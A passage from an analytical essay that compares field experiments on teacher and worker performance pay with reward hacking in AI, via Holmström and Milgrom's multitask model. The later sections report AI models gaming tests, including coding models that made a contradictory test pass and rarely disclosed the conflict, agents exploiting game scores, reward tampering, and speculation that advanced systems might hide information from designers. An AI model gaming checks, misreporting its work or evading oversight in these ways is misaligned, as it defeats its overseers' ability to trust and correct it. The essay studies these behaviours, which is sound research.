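Glewwe and colleagues found no measurable harm to anything the prizes left out, so teachers did not seem to neglect unrewarded work. The contrast between the two exams is also uncertain, because the estimates are imprecise and the difference between the gains is not statistically significant. The coaching may also have had some value, by giving poorer children the exam practice that was already available to better-off children.

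### Gains in unrewarded subjects in India

A similar scheme in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh had quite different results. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, randomly divided 300 rural government schools into three equal groups. One group offered bonuses to individual teachers, another offered them to each school's teachers jointly, and the third offered none. The bonuses depended on pupils' progress in mathematics and language and averaged about 3 percent of annual salary.

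After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. They were also ahead by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies, although neither subject earned a bonus. Coaching does not explain this well, because the pupils did better on both new and repeated questions, and on questions that tested understanding as well as mechanical ones. The gains in the rewarded subjects also continued to grow. Muralidharan (2011), in *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay*, reports that pupils who spent all five years of primary school under individual bonuses were ahead by 0.54 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.35 in language.

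Slack effort is part of the explanation. An earlier survey had found a quarter of Indian primary teachers absent on any given day and fewer than half teaching. The bonuses did not improve attendance, but teachers taught more, and more effectively, when they were present. In the 1991 model, however, slack cannot produce gains in unrewarded subjects without some link between the subjects. If the tasks are substitutes, effort on the unmeasured one falls, even when slack makes the extra measured work worth more than that loss.

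The link may lie in the teacher's work. One teacher usually takes a class for every subject, and preparing properly for mathematics may make it easier to teach science well too. It may instead lie with the pupils, since a child who reads better can learn more from a social studies book. Muralidharan and Sundararaman favour the second explanation because, once they allowed for each pupil's progress in mathematics and language, being in a bonus school made almost no further difference to scores in the unrewarded subjects. But a teacher who worked harder at everything would produce the same pattern, because progress in language would then reflect that general effort.

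If pupils learned more science because they read better, their teachers may still have spent less time teaching it. The study would then be consistent with effort substitution, but it would still count in favour of the bonus, because reading lessons would be worth more than the reading scores alone (a higher B₁ in the 1991 formula).

It is unclear why teachers in Kenya and India behaved so differently. The size of the reward is unlikely to explain it. The Indian bonus of 3 percent of annual pay is about 36 percent of a month's pay, which is within the range of the Kenyan prizes, though only about half of the Kenyan schools won one. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that limited rewards for a whole school may encourage low-effort ways of raising the score, while strong individual rewards may encourage lasting effort. The Indian results partly support this: after two years, the gain was 0.28 standard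 deviations under individual bonuses and 0.15 under group bonuses. Muralidharan and Sundararaman also cite trials of performance pay in New York and Tennessee that found no effect on learning.

### Falsified scores

Cheating was rare in both trials. Teachers at one Kenyan school colluded with the exam monitors, and there were two cases of cheating in Andhra Pradesh. Outsiders supervised the exams in both places, and nobody's job depended on the results.

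Results were worse where more depended on the scores. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt estimated that 4 to 5 percent of elementary school teachers in Chicago helped their pupils cheat, and that cheating increased after the city introduced high-stakes testing. In Atlanta, as Holmström recounts, investigators found that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a 2009 test and that 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers. Eleven teachers were convicted of racketeering in 2015. Some school districts in Virginia raised scores by serving lunches with more calories on test days.

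Detecting each response requires a different check. Auditing the scores would have exposed the Atlanta teachers but not the Kenyan ones, whose pupils earned their marks. A second exam in a different format was needed to show how narrow those gains were. In Fujian the output figures were accurate, so only inspecting the goods could reveal what had happened to quality.

### When diversion is large

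Of the conditions for serious neglect, hidden quality has the strongest support. The evidence from the journal's referees and from the two experiments in the same Fujian factory supports it, and in each case the comparison is between similar people doing similar work. The evidence that workers on a fixed wage divert more effort than those on piece rates is weaker because it comes from a comparison between factories.

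The amount of spare effort people have is a poor guide, on its own, to how a bonus will affect the rest of their job. Fixed-wage factory workers in Fujian and teachers in Andhra Pradesh both had plenty, but when bonuses were introduced, the factory workers let quality slip while the teachers' pupils improved in every subject tested. Spare effort seems to determine how much people can respond to a bonus, and the effect on their other work seems to depend on how it is connected to the rewarded task. Speed competes with care in almost everything a factory worker does, but teaching reading need not take effort away from social studies.

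The model also predicts that diversion grows with the strength of the incentive. None of these experiments tested this by varying the size of the bonus for the same task, so belief in it rests on theory and scandals.

### Holmström's later view

Holmström emphasizes scandals in his Nobel lecture, including Atlanta, Wells Fargo and the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. He thinks pressure on BP's exploration arm for measurable results probably contributed to lapses in safety. He concludes more generally that strong financial incentives inside firms "can be very dysfunctional", and argues that it is usually best to avoid them and sometimes to do without performance pay entirely. Baskin reports in *In Nobel Prize lecture, lessons for managing employee incentives* that Holmström considers performance pay better suited to stable industries and to jobs where success is easy to quantify.

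In Holmström's first job, at the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom, headquarters sent him to collect data for a computer model that would guide investment. Factory staff wanted to know which numbers would secure money for their own plans. He proposed dropping the model and making factories pay a market-like price for funds. He now considers that proposal a mistake because it tried to bring the market inside the firm, where job design, rules and promotion can do much of what bonuses do. He remarks that Kerr's essay could have warned Wells Fargo but offered little in place of the incentives it criticised.

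Holmström adds that a new accounting measure can change behaviour markedly even with a modest bonus or none, because employees want to impress their superiors and learn from the measure how to do so. The encouraging letter in Fujian may have worked in a similar way. If so, a principal who pays a fixed wage but keeps publishing the score still gives employees an incentive to chase it.

The experiments give a more favorable picture of performance pay than the lecture does. Good output rose in Fujian, Indian pupils learned more even in subjects that earned no bonus, and the damage to unrewarded care in Britain was small. Scandals are a biased sample because bonus schemes that work well don't become scandals. But the factory bonus, though generous, lasted only about a day for each worker, and the rewards in the school trials were worth only a few percent of a year's pay. None of these experiments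 put workers under the sustained pressure found at Wells Fargo, which measured its branch managers every day and kept raising their sales goals.

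## What carries over to reward hacking in AI, and what does not

### Kerr, Goodhart and the AI literature

Kerr's essay had reached AI research by 2016, when Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues cited it in two papers. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites it to show that misaligned incentives are not peculiar to machines, and *The Off-Switch Game* cites it when comparing a person and a robot to a company and its employee. Later papers often do not cite it. Dharna and colleagues tell 26 stories of AI systems that found unexpected solutions, several of which would fit in Kerr's essay, but they cite Goodhart instead. Wang and Huang build on Holmström and Milgrom and on Baker, and do not cite Kerr either. Many AI researchers seem to have independently rediscovered the pattern Kerr described.

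Dharna and colleagues also describe a case, separate from the 26 stories, that shows what the 1991 model adds to Goodhart's law. In the computer game NetHack, the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. AI agents so rarely manage this that they would learn nothing from a reward for it alone, so researchers usually reward the game's score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters.

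Dharna and colleagues call this an instance of Goodhart's law, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) lists among the sources of reward hacking. The law describes the outcome without explaining it. The score still recorded kills accurately, just as the output figures in Fujian stayed accurate while quality slipped. In the 1991 model's terms, each turn spent killing monsters took a turn away from descending, and killing was evidently the easier way to score. Unlike Goodhart's law, the model also predicts that a proxy will do less harm when the rewarded work makes the unrewarded work easier.

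### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, brought the 1991 model into the discussion of AI rewards. Employment contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee every circumstance, describe it and prove afterwards what happened. A reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's actions, has gaps for similar reasons. Designers cannot think of everything, engineering is costly, and nobody yet knows how to make some goals learnable. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore regard faulty rewards as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and want designers to look for the best incomplete reward, as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

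Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate multitasking with a self-driving car. A designer can reward the car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but can hardly specify the courtesy towards other drivers that keeps traffic moving. They suggest rewarding quick arrival less than it is worth, so that an unreliable reward for courtesy can still have an effect. In some cases they would leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward. Holmström gives the same advice about the salesperson and the firm's reputation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue by analogy and do not test the advice on a learning system.

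They also explain why incomplete contracts cause less trouble among people. Someone paid for each box she moves will walk around a vase in her way, even if her contract does not mention vases, because she expects blame or a bill if she breaks it. Law and custom supply the terms that the contract leaves out. A robot rewarded for each box it moves has no such reason to avoid the vase.

### Neglect and tampering

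The 1991 model describes neglect, in which the agent puts too little effort into whatever the measure leaves out, but the measure stays accurate. In tampering, the agent interferes with the measure itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of a system that alters the program computing its reward, or that program's output. Holmström and Milgrom take the measure as given, except when they consider an agent who can lower his own measured performance at no cost, which comes close to tampering.

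Language models that confidently state falsehoods are an example of neglect. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the vast majority of evaluations mark each answer as right or wrong and give "I don't know" zero points. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores better, averaging 0.1 points. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that most mainstream evaluations reward hallucination and proposes changing how they score uncertainty. If a wrong answer lost a full point, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right exceeded one half. Kerr's insurer made a similar mistake when it counted underpayments but not overpayments. But the testers are better placed than the homeowner in Proposition 1 because they can count wrong answers, so they need not weaken the reward for right ones.

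In a recent experiment, AI models both left out work that was not rewarded and interfered with a test. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave five models 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. One program had to recognise palindromes while ignoring case and punctuation, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Ozer and Nti told the models to follow the specification and leave the test file alone. They also said that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed, which no correct program could achieve.

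GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 percent of its 120 attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 percent. Two Claude models never cheated. These figures overstate tampering in the strict sense, because they include attempts where the model left the test file intact but wrote a program that gave the wrong answer needed to pass the faulty test. The three models recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 95 percent of episodes but clearly disclosed it in only 27 percent. Acceptance did not depend on disclosure, so the models neglected a quality that was not rewarded. But competition for effort can hardly be the reason, because a warning takes one sentence.

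The idea of an incomplete contract fits these results better. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification took priority over a contradictory test, the models did not cheat in any of 280 further attempts. These included attempts by two more models that had previously cheated in 69 and 100 percent of episodes. Supplying the missing term took only one sentence once someone had noticed that it was missing. Telling the models that a human auditor would review every file change had no significant effect after correction for multiple testing, whereas people tend to protect quality when someone can see it. The models were not being trained during the experiment, so the results reflect habits they already had, and we cannot tell from them which rewards produced those habits.

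### A proof that reward hacking is inevitable

Wang and Huang claim to prove that any limited evaluation leads to reward hacking. They assume that the quality of an AI system's work has several dimensions, that the evaluation has fewer, that the system responds to the evaluation, and that the system has finite resources. They also make a fifth assumption, about tools.

In their model, the system divides a budget of effort among the qualities. Effort eᵢ produces g(eᵢ) units of quality i, with diminishing returns, and each unit is worth wᵢ to the principal. The system behaves as if each unit were worth

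λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a quality that the evaluation covers, and

(1 − λ)wᵢ for one that it misses.

These are the effective weights. Here rᵢ is the weight the evaluation gives to quality i, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the principal's own aims, drives behaviour.

The proof compares the system's division of effort with the ideal one. Both use the whole budget, so only the relative sizes of the weights matter. The ratio of effective weight to true weight is 1 − λ for an unevaluated quality, and it is higher for every evaluated quality because rᵢ is positive. If the system gave an unevaluated quality its ideal effort or more, it would have to give every evaluated quality more than its ideal effort, and the total would exceed the budget. Every unevaluated quality must therefore get less than its ideal effort.

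The reasoning is sound, but the assumptions already contain most of the conclusion, because a fixed budget makes every quality a substitute for every other. In the 1991 model, whether tasks compete depends on C₁₂, and a bonus can also increase total effort. Wang and Huang's basic model could not reproduce the gains in unrewarded subjects in Andhra Pradesh. They accept that links between qualities would weaken the distortion, but expect some distortion to remain.

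A single score can depend on every quality of a piece of work. If the score is w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + w₃q₃, where the q's are the amounts of each quality and the w's match the value the principal places on them, a system that maximises it will choose exactly the ideal division of effort. Wang and Huang therefore fail to answer the critic who proposes a single judge for the whole piece of work, because they assume that a single score supplies one dimension of feedback and leaves all other directions uncontrolled. The difficulty is getting the weights right, which is Gibbons's problem of the angle between the measure and the principal's values.

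The same mistake weakens their result about tools. Each pair of tools that interact adds a quality to check, so if all pairs interact, 10 tools bring at least 55 qualities and 100 tools at least 5,050. Wang and Huang infer that an evaluation budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools will cover a shrinking share of those qualities. That follows if evaluators must check the qualities one at a time. But a judge who looks at whether the whole job succeeded may respond to many interactions without listing them, though the judge can also miss some.

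Wang and Huang also claim that, if all qualities have the same production function, the system will supply too much of any covered quality whose evaluation weight exceeds its true weight. A small example refutes this. Let g = 2√e and λ = 0.5, with a budget of 3 and three qualities that each have a true weight of 1. The evaluation gives the first quality a weight of 1.2 and the second a weight of 5, and does not cover the third. With this g, the system divides effort in proportion to the squares of the effective weights.

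| Quality | Evaluation weight | Effective weight | Ideal effort | Actual effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Second | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2.58 |
| Third | none | 0.5 | 1 | 0.07 |

The evaluation overweights the first quality, yet that quality receives about a third of its ideal effort because the second absorbs most of the budget. The total value of the work falls from 6 to 4.93. In this example, the system supplies too much of a quality only if that quality's effective weight is more than 1.87 times its true weight, so being merely greater is not enough. This matters in practice because Wang and Huang want developers to calculate these ratios before releasing a system. Developers who used their threshold would predict too much of the first quality when the system would supply too little. The ratios still correctly rank the three qualities from most undersupplied to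 most oversupplied, relative to their ideals.

### What a weak incentive means for a trained model

Lowering α changes the agent's behaviour in the 1991 model because he weighs pay against the effort required and against the work he would do anyway. A system that only maximises reward has nothing to weigh the reward against. If its designers halve every reward, its options keep the same ranking, so its best behaviour doesn't change. Lowering the reward for a car's speed relative to the reward for courtesy does change the ranking, but only if the designers already reward courtesy.

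The obvious counterpart of a fixed wage is a constant reward, and a theorem in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* seems to support using one. The paper calls a proxy reward hackable if some change in behaviour raises it while lowering the true reward. The theorem applies when the system may choose its actions with any probabilities and the true reward is not constant. Under those conditions, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant or ranks all possible behaviours exactly as the true reward does.

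The paper's example of a cleaning robot helps to show why. Cleaning the attic, bedroom or kitchen is worth 1 each, but the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom. This proxy is unhackable if the robot must either always clean a given room or never clean it, but hackable if the robot can choose at random. Cleaning the attic half the time and no other room scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the attic 40 percent of the time, scores lower on the proxy, at 0.4, but higher on the true reward, at 1.4.

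The comparison between a constant reward and a fixed wage is an inference and holds only partly. Under Proposition 1, a fixed wage works because the builder does some useful work without a bonus, whereas a constant reward gives an untrained network nothing to learn from. The theorem also concerns whether optimising a proxy could ever do harm, while Holmström and Milgrom ask which incentive is best on balance. In the first row of the earlier worked example, a bonus of 0.5 draws effort away from unmeasured work but still raises the joint surplus, so a hackable measure can be worth using.

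Methods that keep a model near its starting behaviour are a closer match. A language model learns a great deal from text before reward training begins, so its starting behaviour already has some value, like the work the builder does for a fixed wage. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) builds on a 2025 definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, in which reward hacking occurs when optimising a proxy leaves the true reward lower than under a given "reference policy". The designers know how strongly the proxy and the true reward correlate in the situations the reference policy encounters, but not how the two compare elsewhere.

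Liu and colleagues train the system to do as well as possible under the least favourable true reward that fits this correlation, r. Their objective is r times the proxy reward, minus √(1 − r²) times a penalty for departing from the reference policy. The penalty's weight relative to the proxy's is about 0.5 when r is 0.9, 1.7 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.1. When r is zero, the proxy term disappears and no policy has a better guarantee than the reference policy. In five test environments, their methods had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' earlier method.

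At that limit the designers stop rewarding measured work and rely on what the model already does, which is in effect a fixed wage. This comparison is also an inference, and the reasons for caution differ. Liu and colleagues hold the system back because they do not know where the proxy will fail. The homeowner knows what a punctuality bonus would do, and a fixed wage is best for her even if she can measure punctuality perfectly.

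### Agents without wages

An AI system in training receives no salary, cannot turn down the job and bears no financial risk, so the salary β and the risk term ½rα²σ² have no counterpart. This matters little because Proposition 1 does not require risk aversion. The system also has no cost of effort, which matters more because tasks in the 1991 model compete through that cost. Limits on computation or answer length may play a similar role, but researchers would have to check in each case whether two qualities compete at all.

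A larger difference is where the agent's aims come from. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observed that the agents in economic models are people with their own desires. They argued that misalignment in AI comes entirely from what the principal knows and the agent does not, because designers who could describe the correct reward could program it in.

*The Off-Switch Game* models a robot whose only objective is to benefit a person. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to her, and she knows which but the robot does not. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, but letting her switch the robot off if the action is bad is worth 5. The robot therefore has reason to leave its off switch alone without being paid to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this incentive weakens if the person often makes mistakes or the robot is confident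 that it knows what she wants.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield agree that designers do not bargain with machines over rewards, but they think the two can still be in conflict. Once training begins with a reward that differs from what people want, the system and its designers pursue different goals. A sufficiently advanced system might withhold information to keep its designers from changing the reward.

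*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes a growing use of economic tools in the design of training and oversight. People disagree about whether economics should also make us less worried. The economist Robin Hanson argued in a 2019 blog post, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, that research on principals and agents gives no reason to expect much worse failures as agents become more capable. On his account, principals typically lose a limited "agency rent", the extra reward an agent can extract.

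Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) that this research neither supports nor rules out a catastrophe. Its models rarely include an agent far more intelligent than the principal, and usually assume that the parties can enforce their contracts. I find the reply persuasive for the 1991 model, since its agent can work on the wrong task but cannot seize control of the measure. Wang and Huang conjecture that, above some level of capability, a system will put effort into making its work harder to evaluate, and that greater capability could then leave the principal worse off.

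### Training as a remedy

Kerr considered training people to share an organisation's goals and doubted that it would work. The idea is worth reconsidering for AI, because developers help to form a model's aims. In Wang and Huang's terms, successful training lowers λ. If λ falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in the example above, effort on the unevaluated third quality rises from 0.07 to 0.64, with no change in the evaluation.

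In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues tried such training on older versions of Anthropic's Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Kenyan teachers got a similar result when they coached pupils for the exam that determined the prizes.

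Jack Lindsey (December 2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives a less encouraging account from the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This resembles Kerr's doubt about training, except that an employer has to overcome aims that people already hold, while a developer has to find out which aims the training has produced. A model that has learned only how to behave in the tests will pass them as easily as one that has learned what its developers intended, so developers need to observe it in situations unlike those in training.
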